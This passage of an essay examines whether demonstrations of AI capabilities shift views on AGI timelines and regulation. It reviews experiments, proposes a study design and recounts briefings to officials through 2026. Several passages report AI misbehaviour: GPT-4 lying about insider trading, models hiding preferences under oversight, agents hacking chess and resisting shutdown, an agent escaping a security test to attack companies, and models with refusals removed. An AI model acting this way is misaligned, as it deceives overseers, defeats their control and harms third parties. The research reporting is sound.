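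The study is too small to show that experts' views can't be changed. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, only a very large difference of about 0.85 standard deviations is reliably detectable. Asking the same people before and after lowers this threshold, perhaps to 0.5 if their answers are fairly stable. Even then, the study rules out only effects several times larger than the effect of using ChatGPT on the British participants.

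In their comments, several experts objected to how a reading projected past trends forward. One wrote of extrapolating from a graph that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that". People who present METR's time horizons to a technical audience should expect this objection, and they need to explain why the trend will continue as well as show the graph.

Kestin and Soares (2026) got a clearer response in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Attendees gave their probability that AI would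 cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

| How much people had heard about the topic | Number | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
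| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, since people who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose minds had just changed may have decided in hindsight that they had known less than they thought, which would produce some of the same pattern.

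The study had no control group, but this matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little besides the event could have changed people's views in just over an hour. The bigger worry is that attendees knew which answer the speaker hoped for. Making the survey anonymous reduced the pressure to please but did not remove it. Attrition may also have affected the results, since 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey have no matching second one, and people who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave.

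The audience was also unusual, since it had chosen to attend an event about why everyone will die. Before Soares spoke, its average estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to the question on which Kestin and Soares based theirs. Soares also did not rely on a demonstration. The event is evidence that an hour of argument and discussion can shift estimates by about 10 points, measured the same evening, among people who know a little about AI risk and are curious about it.

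### Showing and telling

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned 2,000 American and British managers to videos about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace labour, or an unrelated subject. The AI videos summarised research findings, so they told managers about AI without showing them what it does. A printed page of GPT-3's prose is a demonstration, because it shows readers what the model can write.

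If people ignored Menon and Zhang's early dates because they didn't believe them, demonstrations may have an advantage. People can see that a program has written a good contract without trusting an expert. But they still have to trust whoever chose the example, and work out for themselves what the contract implies about how near AGI is.

An experiment by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig is closer to the 2022 proposal in this respect than the British experiment is. According to Battiston and colleagues, who describe the unpublished 2025 manuscript, workers watched videos of language models doing the task they did most often in their own jobs. The videos affected support for restrictive measures such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

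If the videos made people want more restrictions on AI, then watching AI and using it have opposite effects on support for limits. That would be understandable, since people who use AI gain a new tool, while people who watch it do their job may see a competitor. It would then be risky to assume that access to ChatGPT affects public opinion in the same way as a well-chosen demonstration. However, the two experiments also used different people, questions and tasks, any of which could produce a difference.

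In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* (2025), Haslberger planned to compare two kinds of video, shown to 3,000 people in the US and 3,000 in Germany. One kind presents experts' predictions about AI's economic effects, and the other simulates a personal encounter with AI as a coworker or competitor. Each has a positive and a negative version. Haslberger expected the predictions to matter more for abstract policies that steer technology, and the encounters to matter more for concrete compensation. The conference abstract gives these hypotheses but no results.

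Even with results, this design would leave part of the 2022 question open. Because the encounter is simulated, viewers learn what it might feel like to work beside an AI system but not what any real system can do. A staged picture of machines ruling over people has the same weakness. The outcomes are also opinions on social policy and include no estimate of when AGI will arrive.

### The missing experiment

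No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see a demonstration of AI's capabilities and then asked when they expect AGI. Menon and Zhang measured something like timelines, but after showing people a forecast instead of a demonstration. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that they suggested following the same people over several waves, or studying reactions to specific AI systems instead of abstract forecasts. A single experiment could do both by tracking the same people's reactions to specific systems over time.

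It would need at least three groups, and a fourth would separate showing from telling:

| Group | What participants get | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | A current model's answers to a few prompts | Compared with neutral text, the effect of seeing what AI can do now |
| Comparison | Answers to the same prompts from models released in, say, 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2026 | Compared with a single output, the effect of seeing how fast AI has improved |
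| Description | A text stating what each of those models could and couldn't do, without their answers | Compared with the comparison group, the effect of showing over telling |
| Neutral text | Something of similar length on an unrelated subject | A baseline |

If people lack a sense of how fast AI is progressing, the comparison group should shorten its timelines more than the single-output group. But it could also shorten them less, because a participant who sees three poor answers and one good one may remember mostly that AI makes mistakes.

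The researcher should write a pool of perhaps 50 prompts in advance, give each participant a few at random, and use every model's first answer, because a single spectacular prompt would only test that prompt. Campaigners will choose their best examples, so the researcher could also show those to another group and measure how much selection adds.

#### What to ask

Participants should see the same definition of AGI every time they answer. They should give the probability that it will exist by, say, 2030, 2040 and 2060, so that people who would answer "never" stay in the analysis.

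Asking for a year instead would make the averages very noisy. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will have experiences of its own, members of the public guessed what other people would answer. When the answer was a year, half of the guesses fell between 2030 and 2070, but a few were so remote that the standard deviation was 433 years. When the answer was a probability by a fixed date, the standard deviation was between 25 and 29 percentage points. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 5 points on a probability question but an implausible 87 years on a question that asks for a year.

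Researchers can use the same questionnaire to cover the other steps of the chain. They should ask whether AI could do tasks unlike the ones on display, how worried participants are about AGI, and which precautions they favour. They should also offer a real petition or a letter to a representative, because Battiston and colleagues found a gap between promising to sign and signing. They should ask whether participants want AI developed faster or would like to invest in it, since some people will respond to the same material that way.

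#### How many people

The sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose each group has *n* people and the true difference between two groups is *d* standard deviations. Chance alone makes the measured difference vary with a standard error of √(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 15.7/d², or roughly 16/d²

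An effect of 0.2 therefore requires 400 people in each group, or 1,600 across four groups. Halving the effect quadruples the sample, so an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 across four groups.

Judging by the experiments above, 400 participants per group looks like the optimistic end of what to plan for. Using ChatGPT changed opinion on the threat to humanity by about 0.2 standard deviations. The pessimistic speech changed demand for intervention by 0.14, close to what the research on vivid messages found when outlying studies were excluded. These effects are only a rough guide because the experiments measured different outcomes.

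Effects are also likely to shrink at each step from opinions of AI's abilities to timelines to concern. Suppose a demonstration raises people's opinion of what AI can do by 0.4 standard deviations, and half of each change carries over to the next step. Timelines would then shorten by 0.2 standard deviations and concern would rise by 0.1. A study with 400 people per group would probably detect the shorter timelines but miss the added concern, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that the two are unrelated.

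Comparing two kinds of demonstration requires samples just as large. If seeing a single output changes people's timelines by 0.2 standard deviations and seeing a comparison across generations changes them by 0.3, the difference is 0.1, and researchers need 1,600 people in each group to tell which changes timelines more. They can afford samples this large from the general public, but could hardly recruit that many legislators.

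Asking everyone for their estimates beforehand would save a lot of money, because researchers could adjust for the earlier answers and recruit fewer participants. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, a study needs only about half as many (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). But someone who has just written down 30% may stick to it to be consistent, or may guess that the researcher wants to see it rise. Asking a week earlier, among questions on other subjects, would reduce both problems.

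#### Weeks later

A brief change in people's views is of little use to anyone hoping for new laws, so the experiment needs a follow-up after a month or more. Many participants may not return for it. Battiston and colleagues' follow-up had about 26% of the original participants. At that rate, a researcher who wants 400 people per group at the end has to start with about 1,530 per group, though paying people more to return could reduce this number considerably. Those who return may also be more interested in AI than those who don't, so the researcher should check whether the groups lost similar numbers and kinds of people.

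The follow-up is also useful because participants who have just seen an impressive demonstration can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear about AGI. They have less reason to say it a month later, in a survey that doesn't mention the demonstration.

If the demonstration shortens timelines and also raises concern, the shorter timelines may not have caused the concern, although the 2022 proposal assumes they would. The researcher would have randomised only the demonstration, which could have frightened people directly, for instance by making them think of their jobs or of fake pictures. To test whether shorter timelines raise concern, a researcher has to change some people's timelines without showing them anything frightening. Menon and Zhang tried to do this with forecasts, but people mostly kept their own dates.

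## Demonstrations made for policymakers, and how policymakers responded

Several organisations show AI to officials. One of them, AI Digest, has written about how it designs its demonstrations and why it struggles to tell whether they work. AI Digest was launched by Sage, a US charity, in October 2023 and had published ten explainers and demonstrations by June 2025. Its team wants policymakers and the public to be well informed, and argues that reading papers or reports is no substitute for exploring what real AI systems do.

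### How AI Digest designs a demonstration

In AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a request for funding from 2025, the team lists four principles:

- **Viscerality:** show people what AI does instead of telling them, preferably by letting them try it.
- **Informativeness:** leave readers with accurate conclusions that are general enough to help them predict AI and its effects.
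- **Importance:** concentrate on the capabilities that will matter most, such as speeding up AI research, acting autonomously and deceiving people.
- **Immediacy:** put as much as possible at the start, and keep it short.

The 2022 proposer mainly asked for visceral demonstrations. Informative ones are harder to make. An AI-generated picture of a corgi on a beach is visceral, but it doesn't help an official predict whether AI will be able to draft a law two years from now.

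*How fast is AI improving?* shows answers from GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 side by side and lets readers choose what to test. AI Digest also gives rough training costs of $4,600 for GPT-2, $690,000 for GPT-3 and $50 million for GPT-4. That is about an 11,000-fold rise in the four years the comparison covers, and another rise of that size would bring the cost of a single training run to more than $500 billion. AI Digest says spending on the most capable systems has tripled every year over the long run, a rate at which the same increase would take about eight and a half years.

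Researchers also find cheaper ways to train models, so progress doesn't depend on money alone. But a reader who extrapolates from the four answers by eye is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that spending or efficiency will keep rising at an exceptional rate.

A demonstration of this kind also goes out of date. The newest model in the explainer, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, and in mid-2025 the team was still planning an overhaul. An official who thought GPT-4 was the best AI available then would have underestimated AI progress, and might have expected AGI later than the evidence justified.

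AI Digest's other main project, AI Village, lets the public watch AI agents work live. Models from different companies share an environment and pursue a goal together. Viewers can see the agents get stuck as well as succeed, which reduces the problem of selected examples.

It is still hard to draw conclusions from watching the agents. Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 in grants to the project, commented that the sample was effectively tiny and that he didn't know how far to trust the set-up. When an agent fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause is clumsy tools or a model that isn't good enough. Becker valued the Village more as science than as communication, and thought it remarkable that models could get nearly perfect scores on difficult benchmarks yet fail to carry out basic experiments.

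### Whether AI Digest changes decisions

AI Digest reports that the UK civil service uses *How fast is AI improving?* and a demonstration of an AI agent in its training materials on frontier AI. Congressional staff at a panel on agents also saw a video of AI Village. This is evidence that the material reaches officials, but AI Digest has not measured what they believed before and after seeing it.

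The AI Digest team expects its most important effects to be brief and hard to detect. It gives a hypothetical example in which a White House aide uses one of its charts in conversation and a senior official then changes an important decision. AI Digest would probably not hear about such a conversation. The team therefore collects anecdotes, gives more weight to those involving influential people, and tries not to optimise for page views. It had about 15,000 mailing-list subscribers and around a million views on Reddit, but thought influential readers were much rarer on Reddit than on Twitter.

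Collecting anecdotes is reasonable when the intended audience is a few hundred people. But the makers of a demonstration hear from grateful users much more often than from officials who were indifferent or who decided that their country should build more AI.

AI Digest also doesn't aim mainly at policymakers. Its team expects to influence governments largely through others, such as journalists, experts and educated members of the public who follow AI. That may well be sensible, but it adds steps between a demonstration and a decision, which makes the demonstration's effect even harder to trace.

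### Sam Altman's dinner with Congress

On 15 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House of Representatives at a dinner that lasted about two hours. CNBC (2023) reports that Altman had ChatGPT write a bill dedicating a post office to Ted Lieu, the Democrat who co-hosted the dinner, and then a speech for the Republican co-host, Mike Johnson, to introduce the bill. Johnson thought the demonstrations had amazed many members, and added that "it kind of also freaked us out". A CNN report carried by KTVZ describes the audience as "riveted" and much amused.

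Legislators could judge this demonstration for themselves, since they know what a bill and a floor speech should look like. But a bill naming a post office is about the easiest kind to write, and Altman was there to explain what the demonstration meant. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, took away that AI is a tool rather than a creature, and that it will do tasks rather than jobs. He thought the conversation had helped to refute some of the hype. If it changed his estimate of when AGI would arrive, it may have pushed the date later.

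Little legislation followed at first, despite a long campaign by Altman. He asked the Senate for regulation the next day, but Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules. According to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), he had also demonstrated ChatGPT at a breakfast for more than 20 lawmakers and discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress.

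Two years later, the Senate held a hearing on how the US could outcompete China in AI. Altman warned senators there against ill-considered rules that would slow American companies down (Fortune, 2025). AI had improved a great deal, but both Altman and the committee were less focused on safety than in 2023.

The dinner's two hosts had watched the same program write the same bill, but they later took different approaches to regulating AI. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that in June 2026 Johnson, by then Speaker of the House, was discussing what a "light touch" approach should look like. The following month Lieu proposed giving the government power to shut down dangerous models. Their responses to AI evidently depended on much besides the demonstration.

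### The UK and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited Downing Street and talked about AI with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025).

In November the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where a government taskforce showed delegates an experiment by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. GPT-4 played a trader at an imaginary investment firm, acted on an inside tip and then denied having done so. Sunak had announced the UK's AI Safety Institute the week before the summit, so the demonstration can't have been the reason for creating it, though it may have helped to justify the institute to other governments.

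### Showing officials what could go wrong

Most demonstrations by nonprofits have been about misuse. On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for laws against catastrophic AI risks, brought research groups from 14 universities to a House office building. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) reports that Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried systems that cloned voices, designed viruses and misrepresented where drones were deployed.

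MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI*, an account by students at MIT, describes two exhibits. One used synthetic voices to make automated phone calls to businesses, so staff could imagine the same system flooding their office with calls from fake constituents. The other drew on research in which a model hid its preferences when it detected human oversight. The students presented policy recommendations alongside the exhibits, including mandatory outside audits of the most advanced models.

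Two days after the exhibition, the Center for AI Policy said it was confident that the event would help motivate Congress to legislate. It named no resulting bill or change of position, though two days was too soon to expect one.

CivAI, a Californian nonprofit, uses public information and ordinary AI tools to make fake emails, images and recordings of officials, with their permission. It deliberately leaves policy recommendations out of its demonstrations. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a presentation to legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025 that used the voice and face of Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California Assembly. Lowenthal called it "a wake-up call". Michael Moore, who runs information security for Arizona's secretary of state, showed the same material to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties and found that seeing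 fakes of themselves made more of them understand.

By then 25 states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and Pluribus News doesn't credit any of them to CivAI. Legislators had many real cases to react to, including fake kidnappings and attempts to mislead voters.

CivAI's co-founder Lucas Hansen does fit the 2022 proposal unusually well. He had always expected AI to be hugely consequential, but the release of ChatGPT convinced him that this would happen "in the next couple of years", and he and Siddharth Hiregowdara started CivAI in response. However, Hansen is a software engineer who already took AI seriously, and he was recalling his change of mind more than two years later.

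CivAI has given more than 100 briefings and calls its evidence "incontrovertible" because people can interact with it. That description fits a cloned voice, since Lowenthal can hear how close it comes to the original, but it fits CivAI's newer demonstration about biological risks less well. *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, a TIME newsletter, reports that CivAI showed this demonstration privately about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. Most of those people can't tell whether a plausible answer about laboratory work is right, so they have to rely on an expert.

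### Palisade's demonstrations of AI agents

Palisade Research's work is more relevant to AGI, because it studies what AI agents do when they pursue goals on their own. Volkov (2025), in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, says the organisation builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and describes recording every interaction with a model so that critics can check the results. Palisade has found that some agents cheat at chess by hacking the game's software, and some resist being shut down even when told to allow it.

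According to one staff member, Palisade has also tried in test briefings to show people that AI can reason. The presenters set a simple cipher and give everyone a minute or two to think about it. Then the group watches a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek write out its reasoning as it tries one hypothesis after another and solves the puzzle. People often arrive insisting that AI can't be creative or can't really think, and they stop raising this objection after the exercise. The staff member suspects that many would still agree with it if asked.

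An earlier version used a graduate-level mathematics problem, and participants found it much less interesting. They couldn't follow the problem or the solution, so it seemed to them like the kind of thing computers were already good at. This qualifies Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that success on harder problems raises people's opinion of AI more, because participants in that study saw school mathematics, which most of them could understand. A politician who reads that AI has proved a famous conjecture may have the same difficulty as Palisade's early audiences.

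Palisade Research says in *Help keep AI under human control* that it has briefed executive branch officials and members of both houses of Congress, using METR's trend lines as well as its own results. It also says members have repeatedly cited its research, including in hearings. A citation in a hearing is easier to verify than a private change of mind, but politicians also cite research that supports what they already thought.

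### AI models without safeguards

In 2026 the largest demonstrations for Congress came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre in Nebraska funded by the Department of Homeland Security. NCITE showed House members "abliterated" models, which are models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Anyone can download them and run them privately.

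*House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes a closed session on 22 April. An ordinary model refused to help plan an attack, while an altered one complied. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

The committee invited the researchers back on 1 September for an all-day exhibition, where lawmakers, staff and other federal employees typed their own questions into seven laptops. NCITE (2026) counts more than 5,000 abliterated models, compared with none in 2023. Representative Don Bacon hadn't known such models existed. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, called the experience "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson", in contrast to reading a briefing paper.

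The second invitation is better evidence of an effect than most of these groups can offer, because busy people chose to spend more time on the subject. But the demonstration showed the members that someone can remove an AI model's safeguards. Removing them doesn't make the model more intelligent, so the demonstration gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. It can still make someone more worried about today's AI, and more likely to support laws about it, without changing when they expect AGI.

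A member of Congress also can't easily tell whether a plan on the screen would work. One staff member was shocked when the chatbot answered yes to a question about whether to go ahead with an attack. Someone had altered the model to stop it from refusing, so its answer was poor evidence of the behavior or goals of ordinary models.

### A field experiment on state legislators

The nearest experiment on legislators casts a little doubt on Allende's comparison between demonstrations and briefing papers. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports the experiment, in which Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, gave expert information or just described the think tank, and whether it emphasised technological competition or ethics. They then recorded whether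 anyone clicked a link to find out more, or registered for or attended a webinar.

Compared with the plain description of the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. If 10% of the offices that got the plain description had engaged, for example, the rates would have been 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.6 points.

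Whether the message emphasized economic or social issues made no clear difference to legislators' engagement either. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the economic story, about growing competition between the US and China, and the social one, about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws responded more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and resources.

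The experiment took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and used vivid stories rather than demonstrations. It also measured interest rather than belief. An office that clicked on the story about China may have wanted to slow AI down or to spend more on it. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that officials ignore dry information.

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, a study of beliefs about government budgets, found that legislators' beliefs about what policies would cost were inaccurate and biased, and that expert research made them more accurate. Legislators also largely resembled the public in how much they knew and learned. This is some reason to apply the results of experiments on ordinary people to politicians, although a policy's cost is a much more definite question than the date of AGI.

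### What campaigners report from their briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, mostly explains its argument to politicians in briefings. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti says the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year. More than 110 UK lawmakers joined a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a threat to national security. ControlAI also credits its work with leading to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff and several allied researchers testified.

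The campaign made these claims about its own success, but others can check the debates, hearings and public signatures. Those actions are also much closer to policy than a remark about a wake-up call. If the briefings led to them, politicians don't always need to see a system at work before taking the extreme risks seriously.

Dividing 110 supporters by 200 briefings would give a misleading success rate, since the supporters were not necessarily briefed. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are also likely to be more receptive than those who decline. A better test would offer briefings to a random half of a list of politicians and count later signatures in both halves, including politicians who never replied to the offer.

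ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking their representatives to prohibit superintelligence. A politician who signs after both a briefing and messages from constituents may be responding to either.

### Washington in the summer of 2026

By 2026 officials no longer had to rely on exhibitions to learn what AI could do, because they were dealing with security problems raised by new models. An executive order of 2 June allowed the government to review powerful models for up to 30 days before release if companies agreed. That month the US also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the administration before releasing its new models, but he didn't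 say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

At the end of July, Altman went to Washington to present OpenAI's next models, called Astra. The Information reported that he demonstrated them to regulators, according to a Chinese-language article by Bao Yilong of Wallstreetcn (2026). The models' main strength was that several agents could work together on complex tasks for long periods. In *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, Constantin (2026) describes the briefing as being about a model that had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

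An experimental OpenAI agent escaped during a security test and attacked the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs. This hack was not a demonstration. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reports that Trump responded, "We're looking at controls", but added that he didn't want to stop developers from building new models.

Lieu and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes risky actions that its developer didn't intend. In a statement carried in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, Lieu called the bill a response to an advanced model that had gone rogue. This is unusually good evidence that the incident prompted the bill, because a legislator proposed a specific measure within days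 and gave the incident as his reason. Because the incident was a real accident, it is also much harder than a staged event to dismiss as something arranged to frighten people.

OpenAI's position on regulation also changed. In June Altman had urged Congress to fund testing without requiring companies to get approval for their models. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that by 29 July he supported legislation to slow AI development, and links the change to the rogue agents. Officials who met Altman that week were therefore hearing about OpenAI's new capabilities, its security failure and its new position on regulation at the same time.

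Policymakers also faced other pressures. Days before OpenAI announced the visit, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and set off a fall in technology shares. OpenAI's head of public affairs used Kimi K3 to argue for a single national standard. Hassabis was in Washington to lobby for an independent body to vet AI models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

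The administration said in early August that it had finished its framework for reviewing models, but didn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested edits. Five Democratic senators asked for details, and the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) described the administration's oversight up to then as unpredictable.

Policymakers could support any of these measures without believing that AGI was near, because a model that can hack companies is a security problem regardless of when AGI arrives. Many of the other worries in Congress were also about the present. At a House roundtable on AI in April, Representative Yassamin Ansari raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate, according to an article on Rep. Min's website.

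### Trump's position from September to December

In early September, OpenAI was close to releasing Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process". Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

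Between those two events, on 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Fifteen days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies. On 4 October, he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

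An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The names of the accord and the task force are therefore easy to misread as a sign that timelines have changed. An official document may use the term for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

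In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Later that month he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", though AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

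The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These commitments are more concrete than anything that followed the 2023 dinner, but they are voluntary, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government power to intervene.

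Trump's tone softened between his "hoax" remark in September and his "guardrails" remark in November, but not steadily. He had already talked about controls in July, so the November remark was partly a return to an earlier position. Policy also changed before his tone did, since the accord came two weeks after the "hoax" remark and about a month before the "guardrails" remark.

OpenAI released its mathematics manuscripts, the most striking new evidence of AI's abilities, a week after Trump signed the accord, so their publication cannot explain it. Officials could have known about some of the results earlier, because OpenAI had been briefing them since July, but nobody in the administration is on record citing mathematics as a reason for the accord.

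There are also several political explanations. The midterm elections were on 3 November, and polls had already found most adults uneasy about the pace of AI. A president could respond to that unease without becoming more worried about AI himself. Companies had helped shape the review framework and may have preferred voluntary commitments to a law like Lieu's. Competition with China gave Trump a reason to limit the guardrails, but also something to negotiate about with Xi.

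Trump's reported remarks are about how dangerous AI is and what the government should do about it. They include no date for AGI and no sign that he had revised one. The policy changes of 2026 are therefore evidence that governments can take some precautions as AI becomes more capable, but they are almost no evidence that officials took them because they had come to expect AGI sooner.

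## How publicity can speed up AI development

A politician who watches ChatGPT write a bill may decide to regulate AI, fund more of it, or both, and the funding can speed up development. Publicity may also lead investors to fund what they now believe is possible, rival developers to copy it, and talented people to move into the field.

The size of the reaction to a demonstration is a poor measure of how much it speeds up AI development, because some of the reaction would have happened anyway. Suppose a demonstration persuades a government to start a five-year, $1 billion research programme that it would otherwise have started a year later. For most of that time, the government's total spending is $200 million higher than it would have been, and a year after the programme ends the difference is gone. AGI would arrive sooner by much less than a year, since one government pays for only part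 of the world's research.

It also matters whether people reacted to the demonstration or to the result behind it. Specialists hear about a breakthrough from papers and colleagues even without a demonstration. A demonstration adds to the result's effect only if it reaches people who would otherwise have heard about the result later or not believed it.

### Investors

Large investors need evidence that people want a system, and a public release can provide it. They rarely need a public demonstration to learn that the system works, because they can hire experts and ask for a private look. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company in January 2023. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and already knew a good deal about its models, so it would probably have invested more eventually anyway. ChatGPT's popularity may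 have made the investment larger or earlier, but there is no public record of what Microsoft would have done without it.

Money raised on excitement doesn't always go to AI research. In *AI Superpowers*, the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee describes Chinese founders hurrying to turn their start-ups into AI companies, or just rebranding them, after AlphaGo's victories. Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, overtaking American investors for the first time. But Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, cites a report by the consultancy Deloitte that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake. Financing for the industry then fell from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019. Investment totals overstate how much publicity sped up AI development, because some of the money went to products such as smart speakers labelled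 as AI, which do little to bring AGI closer.

A demonstration can also frighten investors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that many people thought rivalled the best American ones. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* attributes a $1 trillion fall in US technology shares to fear that China had caught up. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. American companies kept building, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes them spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres. They had already committed to expanding, and R1 may have given them reason both to build faster and to doubt that they needed so many chips.

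Warnings about AI can attract investors too. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the source of the frightening scenario that Field gave to AI experts, warned that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. According to Transformer, Aschenbrenner soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Buying existing shares doesn't directly give those companies new money, but a higher share price makes it cheaper for them to raise money.

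### Rivals

A developer can save time by copying a rival only if it learns something new and has the means to use it. The output of the rival's system may show that an approach works, but to learn how it works, the developer usually needs a paper, the code or somebody who helped build the system.

GPT-3 is the best-documented case of publicity speeding up AI development. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined nine language models, including GPT-3. It ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models, followed by donated computing power and then open-source software. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Meta produced OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3, 23 months after that paper.

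DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. They seem not to have realized how useful models like GPT-3 were, or how predictable the benefits of making them larger were. Most other groups lacked the computing power to act on that insight. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, not counting earlier experiments. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed. By 2022 Meta could train its replica for about $1.7 million, partly because chips had improved.

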